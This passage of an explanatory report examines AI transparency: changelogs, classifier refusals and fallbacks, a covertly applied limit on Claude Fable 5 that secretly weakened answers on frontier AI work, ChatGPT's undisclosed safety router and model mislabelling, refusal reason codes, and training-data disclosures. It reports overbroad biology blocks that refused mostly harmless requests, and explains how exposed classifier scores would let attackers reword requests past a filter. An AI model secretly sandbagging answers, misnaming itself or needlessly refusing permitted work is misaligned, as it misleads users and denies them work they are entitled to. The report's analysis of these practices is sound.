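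A more detailed changelog might have helped in April, but it would not have helped these users in August. They were asking for advance notice and continued access, which have more to do with control than with opacity. Companies and users can easily confuse the two because both complaints start with "you changed the model".

The covert limits on Claude Fable 5 fall between the two cases, because Anthropic disclosed them in general terms but planned to hide each use of them. The system card, quoted in Willison (2026), describes measures to make Claude less effective at work on developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. An affected engineer would have received a worse answer without being told, and would probably have blamed the model or the question. Goldman reported that Anthropic retreated after protests, and Fortune (2026) says that the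 backlash led the company to improve its transparency. A changelog entry would not have been enough, because the engineer needed to know whether the limit had applied to a particular answer.

### Pinned versions, retirement notices and outside tests

Pinning a model version protects a customer from new weights under an old name, but gives much less protection against other changes. Someone who had pinned Claude Code to Opus 4.6 would still have received all three changes in the postmortem, because none of them changed the weights. Claude Code also lets people turn off automatic updates, which keeps the program's own code unchanged. But they would then miss its security fixes, including one on April 9 for a flaw that could have let harmful commands run without permission.

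Pins also last only as long as the company allows. In the same entry that announced medium effort, Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude Code for customers who used its own API, and switched those who had pinned either model over to Opus 4.6. Some of them did get a notification, since two days later Anthropic fixed a bug that kept repeating it. A pin does not give customers time to test the replacement if the company can override it on the day it announces the change.

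Retirement notices are meant to provide that time. Anthropic's policy for its API has promised at least 60 days' warning before it retires a model. People who use chatbot apps usually get less warning, or none, although they may depend on the model just as much. Keeping every old model running indefinitely would be expensive, because each one occupies chips even when few people use it. A reasonable compromise would be a stated minimum period that is the same for app users and programmers.

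Independent tests can check whether a model has changed without relying on the company. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code every day on a fixed selection of programming tasks. Its makers started it after Anthropic published an earlier postmortem in September 2025. qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* reported that this tracker had found a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a similar tracker, built so that data could replace the usual argument between users who say a tool is getting worse and users who call that a placebo effect.

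These trackers also need large samples to detect small changes. At 50 tasks a day and a success rate near 80%, the margin of error on one day's result is about 11 percentage points either way, and detecting a three-point fall takes 59 days of results on each side of the change. Even when a drop is significant, its cause may be unclear. The tracker that Feedbagel describes always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the newest model, so either could be responsible for a fall. An automated test that finishes each task in one go would also probably have missed the March bug, which appeared only after an hour's break. Outside tests are most useful for catching large declines and for giving a date to compare with the changelog.

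### What a useful entry contains

All 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index earned its point for changelogs, so having a changelog doesn't show whether a company's record of changes is good. A reader who wants to find out whether a change explains a bad answer needs to know what changed, whom it affects, what effect to expect, and how to reverse it. Here is how four of Claude Code's changelog entries from 2026 compare.

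| Entry | What changed | For whom | Expected effect | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4, medium effort | Yes | Max and Team subscribers | Benefits only | Yes |
| April 1, reasoning summaries off | Yes | Interactive sessions | No | Yes |
| April 7, high effort restored | Yes | API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users | No | Yes |
| April 22, high effort restored | Yes | Pro and Max subscribers | No | No |

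Anthropic mostly recorded what it had changed and for whom, though the March 4 entry was incomplete. It named only Opus 4.6, but according to the postmortem, the change also affected Sonnet 4.6, and later entries show that Pro subscribers and people paying through the API had also been on medium effort. The entries were weakest on the expected effects of the changes. A better March 4 entry, no longer than the original, would have said that Claude Code now spends less time reasoning by default, that Anthropic's tests found much shorter waits and slightly worse results, and that typing "/effort high" restores the old setting.

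Companies have a reason to leave drawbacks out of a changelog, since admitting slightly worse results would make headlines. They also can't always predict a change's effect, as happened with the word limits. In that case, the company can report what it tested and found, and correct the entry later if needed. If the company had reported in the changelog on April 20 that the word limits had reduced coding quality, programmers would have known which four days of work to recheck.

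Anthropic has since added detail to its notes and published a shorter guide. A November 2026 entry records that Claude now sees only the start and end of background commands longer than 1,000 characters, the kind of small change in the model's input that the April notes left out. Anthropic's weekly digest (2026) highlights the features most likely to change how people work. This helps readers who would never read 40 items, but they may disagree with the company about what matters. For example, *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) gives custom colour themes their own heading, with instructions. But it lists the return to high effort for Pro and Max subscribers, which ended seven weeks of complaints about that setting, sixth of twelve items under "Other wins".

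For most people, the changelog entry also has to appear inside the product. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets uses an app that has just started giving shorter answers, she won't know to look for a changelog. The app could show a notice above her next conversation that answers are now shorter and may leave out warnings, with a button to restore longer ones. She would then see it in time to ask for more.

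## Unexplained refusals and published rules of behaviour

A user whose request fails at least knows that something is missing, but she often doesn't know why, and the model may be unable to tell her. The rules that companies publish for their models' behaviour can help her judge whether the model should have refused. To find out what stopped her own request, she needs a record of how it was handled.

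### Four outcomes for one question

Suppose a biology teacher is preparing a lesson on captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. She asks a chatbot how the venom does this and how chemists turned it into a medicine, and she doesn't get a proper answer.

A school chatbot asked about venom may refuse and give the true reason, for example that a filter for biological hazards blocked the question. It may refuse without giving a reason. It may give a false reason, such as that the law forbids it to discuss venom, when the school's software supplier has told it to discuss only mathematics. Or it may write three vague sentences and present them as its best answer, though it could have written a page.

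A reason is true in this sense only if it identifies what stopped this particular request. Citing a company rule about biological hazards is misleading if the rule played no part in the refusal, even if the rule exists. A chatbot can give a false reason without lying. When a user asks why it refused, the model writes a plausible explanation, which can be as unfaithful as a reasoning trace. A true reason can also be incomplete. If the supplier's instruction and the hazard filter would each have stopped the question, a teacher who hears only about the filter will reword her question and be refused again.

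If the model refuses without giving a reason, the teacher can still look elsewhere. A false reason may lead her to look in the wrong place or give up. The vague answer is the worst for her, because she has no reason to look further and may teach the lesson from it.

### Where the question can fail

The model may decline the teacher's question because it was trained to avoid similar ones. It has no record of that training to consult, so while it can tell her that it declined and what seemed risky about the question, its explanation is a guess about its own weights.

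If the system prompt forbids the topic, the model can read that instruction and could quote it, unless the prompt also tells it to keep the instructions secret.

Rules can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets the company vary some rules by product and by user characteristics such as age. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. A verified researcher and the teacher could therefore send the same words and get different results. Such a rule is available to the model only if the software includes it in the model's input.

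A safety classifier may act before the model has written anything. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the new classifiers on Fable 5 screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that could speed up frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the company's latest Opus model, with a notice to the user. In the API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback.

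The replacement model may then answer normally, without knowing that another model came first.

| Cause | What the model itself can report | Where better evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | That it declined, with a guess at the reason | Repeated tests of the model |
| System prompt | The instruction, unless told to hide it | The text sent with the request |
| Account rule | Whatever the software put in its input | The account's settings |
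| Safety classifier | Usually nothing | The classifier's log |
| Routing | Its own name, if the software supplies it | The routing log |

For three of the five causes, then, the surrounding software is a better source of explanation than the model. In Anthropic's API, a classifier's block and a model's own refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", but a separate field names the classifier responsible for a block, so developers can check that field instead of asking Claude.

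### How many refusals are needless

Measured rates of needless refusal depend on which part of the system the company tests. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports very low rates of refusing harmless prompts about topics related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But the company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained two months later. The two statements are compatible because they concern different subjects and different parts of the system, but a biology teacher who had seen only the low rates would still have been surprised by the blocked queries.

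Anthropic deliberately made the block broad because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such people know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The classifier therefore covered clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could serve good or bad ends, and a wide safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

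In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests then fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often.

That figure implies a lot about the launch. Let h be the share of the original fallbacks that Anthropic still considers justified. If the new classifier catches all of those and the mix of requests is the same, h can be at most 15%, so at least 85% of the original fallbacks were needless by the company's own later standard. The share of fallbacks that are needless after the update is

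(0.15 − h) ÷ 0.15

A third of today's fallbacks are needless if h is 10%, and two-thirds are if h is 5%. A user therefore can't work out from the improvement how likely her own fallback was to be a mistake. The assumption that the new classifier misses nothing is also generous, since Anthropic says only that it still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic expects far fewer fallbacks on educational questions, but Fable 5 still hands over requests on toxicology, virology and molecular design that it classifies as dual-use. The teacher therefore can't be sure whether Fable 5 would answer a question about how venom lowers blood pressure or hand it over.

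### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it openly switched users to another model if they triggered the cybersecurity or biology classifiers. It also covertly limited help with building frontier language models, and in those cases Fable 5 itself gave the weaker answer.

The original system card, which Willison quotes, listed three ways of weakening it. Anthropic could modify the prompt, so that the model received something other than what the user had typed. It could also use steering vectors, which push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of the model's weights. A model might detect odd text in a modified prompt, but the other two methods leave no trace in the conversation that the model could report. Camargo's proof about steering also applies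 here, so a user could not have established from the answers alone that Anthropic was intervening.

Critics called this "secret sabotage", which is partly fair. Anthropic had disclosed the practice but would not have told users when it applied. An engineer who had read the card would have had to doubt even good answers about training infrastructure.

Goldman reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But they would have affected some users much more than others. If people building large models sent 0.1% of all requests, for example, the limits could have affected 30% of theirs.

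Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation to developers. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that takes time, while an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and released sooner, with very few false positives. It apologised for making the wrong trade-off and said that, from that week, requests caught by the limits would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason.

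Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, so its 0.03% estimate may not apply to the visible version. Still, an engineer who sees a mistaken refusal can take the question elsewhere, while one who receives a secretly weakened answer may spend days building on it.

The restriction itself remained, and many critics had objected to it as well as to the secrecy. Visible notices could not settle that disagreement. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, protested both at losing access for his work and at the underhand way it happened. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was increasing its own power by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusal.

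The stated reason also varies between documents. The system card describes a safety concern, that Anthropic's model might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, says the same category covers help with "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. Both motives may be real, but a researcher who receives the code "frontier_llm" can tell only which rule stopped her, not how much the company applies it for safety and how much for competition.

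Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The changelog entry records that the safeguard now triggers a fallback, and that a section on the model's welfare still describes the earlier version. The entry omits that the earlier version was hidden from users, so someone who reads only the entry could miss why people had objected.

### The safety router in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users had made a similar complaint nine months earlier, though OpenAI had switched their model and had not set out to weaken its answers. According to a timeline in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation by one person, OpenAI wrote about a routing system for users in acute distress on September 2, 2025. On September 27, a post on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the router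 the next day.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI's September post had presented the router as a safeguard for acute distress, while Turley said it applied to any conversation on sensitive or emotional topics. A user who had read the post would not have expected the router to affect an ordinary conversation about a sad film. As with Fable 5, the company had disclosed the general practice without marking each use, but OpenAI's description was also too narrow.

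Many of the people who objected were paying customers who had chosen a particular model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they were angry about losing it whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after GPT-5 had taken over. The user who posted it was willing to accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was replying. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT was naming the wrong model, which is worse than naming none because it misleads users who check. The label may, however, have shown only which model the user had selected.

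Another subscriber complained about control in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* They wrote that after a long conversation, ChatGPT stayed on a restricted GPT-5 whichever model they selected and whatever they talked about. Turley had said that the system switched models only temporarily, one message at a time. Both accounts could be accurate. If the router considers the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, one sensitive exchange could trigger it repeatedly, which the user would experience as a lock.

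OpenAI's Turley, quoted by Willison, responded to the complaint about secrecy by saying that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is a poor substitute for a label because, if ChatGPT chooses a model for each message, it also chooses one for the question "Which model are you?" The router may send an emotional message to one model and this question to another. The second model could then name itself correctly but mislead the user about which model wrote the earlier reply.

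On October 3, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected automatic mode or a model that doesn't reason. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress as well as its slower reasoning model did. In the release note, OpenAI did not announce a label on each reply.

### What a behaviour specification settles

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by five levels of authority.

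| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and the policies it contains | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | The Spec, OpenAI's detailed policies or its system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | A business using the API, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can change the defaults |
| User | The person chatting, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can change the defaults |
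| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

OpenAI uses "system message" only for text it adds itself, so an ordinary business's system prompt sits at the developer level. The table reflects the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI has since added principles for users under 18, in December 2025, and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", in August 2026. The release notes for those updates mention no change to the order of authority.

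The root rules are mostly prohibitions, covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but should normally write an insulting comic roast if a user asks for one, because the rule against abuse is only a default. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. If it can't carry out an instruction, it should say so, as far as the Spec's confidentiality rules allow, and then do the rest of the task or decline.

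In September 2025, OpenAI changed the Spec's preferred style from refusal to "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. The company expected this to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and more transparent. That depends on whether the model says what it has left out. A page on captopril is a good partial answer if the model says it has omitted how to purify the venom. Otherwise, the teacher could think she has the full account.

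The Spec is most useful for telling whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a policy. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it violates the Spec if it first insists on an ethical justification. A user who gets that response can therefore show that OpenAI did not intend it, whereas without a published rule she could only say that she disliked it.

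The teacher can make a similar case, because nothing in the order of authority obviously forbids explaining a common medicine. But she still can't tell why she was refused. OpenAI says a model may depart from the Spec because its training lags behind the latest text, taught it something unintended or never covered that kind of question, or because it drew the wrong general lesson from its examples. If the model did follow the Spec, it may have refused because of an instruction from the school's supplier, since developers may restrict a chatbot to one subject. The refusal may also have come from monitoring, policy enforcement or another part of the product that the Spec doesn't cover. The published rules help her judge whether the refusal was supposed to happen, but reading further won't tell her what caused it.

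This gap also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments. The company gives developers broad freedom to restrict their chatbots, trusting that those who impose excessive rules will lose customers to less restrictive competitors. This only works if customers know who imposed the rule. A teacher who blames OpenAI for her supplier's instruction may switch to another AI company's chatbot and keep the supplier.

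In the October 2025 Spec, published a month after the dispute over routing, OpenAI committed to being open about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour in consumer products such as ChatGPT. It also promised further transparency when it adapts that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. The company encourages developers to do the same but doesn't require it. It is unclear whether moving a message to a different model counts as adapting a model's behaviour, though the effect on the user is the same.

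Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is Claude's constitution. According to the Fable 5 card, the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values described there. The biology classifier has a separate constitution, a set of rules for which requests to stop and which to allow. If that classifier stopped the teacher's question, it did so under its own rules, before Claude's values came into play, so she might not find the relevant rule in Claude's constitution. In the August announcement, Anthropic explained the change to the classifier's rules with a diagram and a list of subjects, but did not publish the rules themselves.

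### Whether models follow the rules

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few representative scenarios for each. OpenAI plots the results by section for successive models and concludes that the improvement is broad and genuine, though it acknowledges that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

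Covering many rules with few scenarios is a sensible way to look for widespread problems, but it can't show that a model reliably follows any one rule. Suppose a rule has five test scenarios, chosen at random from the situations where it applies, and the model passes all five. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

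A perfect score on five scenarios is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes in a row. The average over hundreds of rules is much more precise, but a user whose request failed usually cares about only one rule. OpenAI describes these tests as one part of a broader strategy that includes more detailed evaluations of particular subjects.

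Anthropic's Fable 5 card reports results on several dimensions of the model's adherence to the company's constitution. As with OpenAI's tests, the company that wrote the rules also tests the model, and Anthropic says it ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. This matters less here than for claims about internal logs, because outsiders can repeat a test of visible behaviour by sending the same requests. However, they can't easily separate the model from the safeguards around it. When a harmless request fails in a chatbot, a classifier that wasn't part of the model's test may have blocked it.

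### Reason codes and notices

Anthropic attaches a reason code to refusals in its API. The code can be one of five categories: cyber, bio, frontier_llm (AI development), reasoning_extraction or general_harms. The API also returns a sentence such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm," which Anthropic advises developers to show to users. The company acknowledges that harmless work can trigger the cyber, bio, frontier_llm and general_harms categories.

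This would help the teacher a good deal. If the code is "bio", she knows that rewording a few phrases or trying another model may work, and that complaining to her school's supplier won't. But the code goes to the developer's software, and she sees it only if the developer displays it. When a refusal doesn't fit any of the five categories, both the category and the sentence are blank. Anthropic describes the blank as a normal, permanent value, so developers can't expect a reason to appear later.

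Notices of a switch have a similar weakness. When one Claude model declines a request in the API and another takes over, the response contains a marker where the handover happened. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later messages in that conversation straight to the replacement, to avoid paying for another attempt that will probably fail. The replies to those messages still name the model that wrote them, but they have no handover marker because no model declined the request. An app that shows a notice only when it finds the marker would show one for the first switch but not for these later replies. The teacher might then believe that her next question, about mitochondria, had gone back to the model she chose. A permanent label on each reply, naming the model that wrote it, would prevent this mistake.

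Companies object that precise reasons help people get round safeguards. This is a strong objection to some kinds of detail but a weak one to labelling a refusal with its category. Anyone probing a filter already learns from a visible refusal that the attempt failed. A label with six possible values (five categories and a blank) adds at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information, less than three yes-or-no answers. It usually adds much less, because a person asking for malware, for example, already knows which category applies.

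Showing a score would be far more dangerous than naming the category. If the software showed that a request had scored 0.92 for biological risk and that the limit was 0.80, an attacker could change one word at a time, keeping each change that lowered the score, until the request passed. Naming the exact phrase that triggered the classifier would help an attacker in the same way. It would also help the teacher more than the category does, so withholding it for security does disadvantage honest users. That is harder to justify where a mistake would do little harm. A supplier that restricts its chatbot to mathematics can tell a pupil exactly which rule applied, since nobody is harmed if the pupil gets round it.

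Anthropic defended hiding the limits on Fable 5 entirely, rather than just withholding their details, on the grounds that any visible sign of them would help attackers. But at the same launch it used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where evasion could do much more harm. If it could accept visible refusals there, the risk of probing alone didn't justify hiding them from AI researchers. Its stronger argument was that a hidden safeguard was quicker to build.

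Companies can also make probing more expensive. Anthropic charges for some refused requests even when the model has written nothing, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts at evasion. As of September 2026, the charge applied to refusals in three categories where the company measures few false positives: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract reasoning. Every refused request also counts towards the customer's usage limits. A researcher who triggers one of these categories by mistake also pays, but one short question costs very little, while an attacker may need to send thousands.

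### Appeals

A reason for a refusal is more useful if the user can do something about a mistake. For refusals over reasoning extraction, Anthropic tells developers to reword the prompt and, if it still fails, to contact support with the request's identification number. Staff can then find the log entry without relying on the customer's description. If Anthropic did the same for the other categories of refusal and put the number in the chatbot's refusal message, the teacher could ask what happened.

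For a single question, though, an appeal will often be too slow. She needs her lesson tomorrow, so an immediate answer from Opus will probably help her more than a correct ruling next week. Appeals are more useful against restrictions that keep affecting someone, such as an age setting or a block on professional research. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists deals with part of that problem in advance by checking the person instead of arguing over each request. It does little for someone who teaches the subject but doesn't qualify.

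Reviewing appeals may require staff to read private conversations, and attackers could use the process to learn what triggers a refusal. A company could limit both risks by asking the user's permission before reading the conversation, and by replying only with the category of the refusal and whether it was a mistake. It could then publish how many appeals it received and how many it upheld. These figures would be skewed, since few people contest a refusal they can easily work around, but they would give outsiders evidence of needless refusals that doesn't depend on test questions the company chose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has dropped its indicators on justification and appeals.

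## Training secrecy, model cards and data summaries

People who complain that a company won't say how it trained a model may want to know whose work it used, whether it uses their conversations, who labelled the data, what values it trained into the model, or how much energy the training took. Companies publish model cards and summaries of their training data, partly because the EU and California now require it. Most of these documents describe broad kinds of data, so readers can rarely learn from them whether the company used a particular book or conversation.

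### Five questions about training

| Question | Who asks it | What the answer would help them decide |
|---|---|---|
| Did you use my work? | Authors, artists, publishers | Whether to sue, ask for payment or block the company's crawler |
| Do you use my conversations? | Anyone who types something private | Whether to opt out, or what to leave out of a message |
| Who wrote and labelled the examples? | Labour groups, business customers | Whether the working conditions are acceptable and the labellers were qualified |
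| What values did you train in? | Schools, governments, users with contested questions | Whether to rely on the model for a subject |
| How much energy did it take? | Buyers with climate targets, energy planners | Which model to choose, or how much power to plan for |

A general answer is enough for some of these people. A school that asks about values can start with the company's behaviour specification, and Anthropic also says that human trainers review Claude's responses during training. But the novelist needs to know whether one book was in the training data, and even an accurate description of the whole dataset doesn't tell her.

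Even specific figures can be hard to use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* records that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its training had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The highest emissions estimate is 150 times the lowest, so the range is little help to a buyer with a climate target. The energy range is much narrower, but the training energy per answer depends on how many answers the model gives. It is about 0.6 to 0.8 watt-hours if the model gives a billion answers, and a thousand times more if it gives a million. AI21 did not disclose its training energy or emissions in 2025.

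### Whether conversations become training data

When the woman asked about ibuprofen, she told a company that she takes blood pressure tablets. She may reasonably want to know whether the company will use that message to train its next model.

In the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form it completed under EU law, OpenAI ticks "No" when asked whether it trained the model on users' interactions with the model. It ticks "Yes" to the next question, about its other products and services, and names ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The answers probably differ because the public could not use Astra before its release, while ChatGPT users were talking to earlier models. Someone who reads only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI did not train Astra on any user interactions.

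The company adds that it "may" train on these conversations, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. The woman can learn from this that her message could end up in the training data and that she can prevent it, which is enough to decide whether to opt out. She still can't find out whether OpenAI has used any of her past conversations.

Asking a company directly about its training data may not help. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* describes formal requests for personal data that researchers sent to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the request for training data. The researchers' groups urged California's privacy agency to confirm that residents have a right to know whether a business used their personal information to train generative AI. Once a company has stripped names from a conversation, it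 may no longer be able to tell whose it was, but it could still say whether an account's settings allowed training on a given date.

Anthropic describes how it handles personal data in model training across two documents. Its notice on model training explains how it may incidentally process personal data about people who are not registered users, and refers registered users to the privacy policy. Someone who uses Claude and also appears on public web pages has to read both. For most users, a sentence beside the training setting in the app would be more useful than either document.

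### Model cards, from two pages to 319

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to report how a model performs for different groups of people, so that anyone choosing a model could compare fairness as well as accuracy. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the cards as short records of a page or two. Their nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

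The proposal's two example cards were for a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. Each program does one job, so its developers can state the intended use and test for it. A chatbot's developers can't do this in two pages, because people use it for thousands of purposes. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 would take more than ten hours to read.

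The extra length has not made training much clearer. The index found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks, but that training data is one of the subjects they are most opaque about. Neither OpenAI's broad list of sources in the GPT-5.6 preview card nor Anthropic's description of its training aims in the Fable 5 card would help the novelist.

There is little direct evidence that people read or understand the cards. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), citing that study, reports that only 44.2% of models had one. But downloads come mostly from developers, who may prefer a documented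 model without reading much of the documentation. Most of the ordinary users in Smith and colleagues' survey had neither heard of nor used system cards. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Regulators need detail that would overwhelm most users, so a long card isn't necessarily a fault, but a company can't point to it as its answer to users.

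### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Blankvoort and colleagues quote the Act's explanation that it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission issued a six-page template for these summaries in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

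A separate set of technical documents is not public. According to the European Commission, companies must make documentation available to businesses that build on their models, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The Act lists the model's known or estimated energy consumption among the contents of the regulators' version, so officials may be able to find out this figure when users can't.

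California's law, AB 2013, applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since January 1, 2022. Developers had to publish their first disclosures by January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that AB 2013 also seems to cover companies that materially modify another developer's model.

| Duty | Who can read the result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | Kinds and amounts of data, main websites crawled, user data, synthetic data, copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content |
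| EU technical documentation | Regulators on request; a version for businesses that build on the model | How the model works and how the company made it, with energy use in the regulators' version |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | Twelve topics, including data sources or owners, copyright, licences, personal information and collection dates |

Neither public document has to cover energy use or the pay of the people who labelled the data.

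OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little a company may decide to publish about its training data. It covers all the company's systems in about 270 words, and part of that text is about advancing science and improving daily life. OpenAI says its data contains trillions of tokens and may include copyrighted material and personal information. The summary refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more detail, but the GPT-5.6 preview card lists nearly the same sources.

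PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed broad descriptions of their training data without details of particular datasets. Goodwin observes that many developers appeared to be waiting for these filings and expects those developers to do the same.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's EU summary for Astra is seven pages long and more informative. The table applies the five questions to it.

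| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work? | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), its own crawler, partners' content and other private datasets | The version of Common Crawl; the names of any websites, partners or private datasets |
| Conversations? | It may use those in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | How many it used |
| Who labelled? | OpenAI and its vendors create data, some with "experienced professionals" | The vendors, and the workers' numbers, countries and pay |
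| What values? | AI-generated examples for safety and for following instructions | The principles behind the examples |
| How much energy? | Nothing | Any figure |

The missing website names matter most to the novelist. The template requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In that field, OpenAI described its most relevant sources by category, including research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", so the novelist has no site to check for her book.

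OpenAI was also vague about licences. When asked whether it had made commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No", and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives and other content.

The reported amounts are too coarse to show whether a particular work was in the training data. The template has three size bands for text, and the middle one runs from a billion tokens to 10 trillion, a 10,000-fold range. OpenAI ticked the top band, which has no upper limit. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, or at most one part in 75 million of a dataset in that band, so even an exact total would not suggest whether the novel was included.

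OpenAI says the crawled data dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015 and says in its California summary that it started collecting data in about 2018. Someone else may have collected the earlier data, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The summary names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and links to a page that lists its internet addresses. Website owners can look for those addresses in their visitor records and tell the crawler to stay away in future. This doesn't help the novelist if OpenAI obtained her book from someone else's site.

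Anthropic's summaries have some of the same weaknesses. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, criticises Anthropic for writing that "some data" was collected up to a certain date without saying when it collected the rest. OpenAI uses almost the same wording for Astra. But the lab also found that Anthropic published separate summaries for models in the same family, which often revealed important differences. Google used one document for a whole family, so readers could not match the data to a model.

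### Grades for the summaries so far

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, and one of those, for Microsoft's Phi-4, wasn't labelled as a summary under the Act. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They scored each summary on up to 242 points, giving 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, with more weight on important points. They combined the scores into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

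The grades measure how well a company filled in the form more than how much it revealed. Bria AI scored highly partly because it trains its image model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The evaluators also couldn't check a closed model's summary against the data. Small differences in the totals mean little. The paper describes the overall score as the average of eight section scores, but Bria's transparency scores average 92.5% and its published total is 87.0%.

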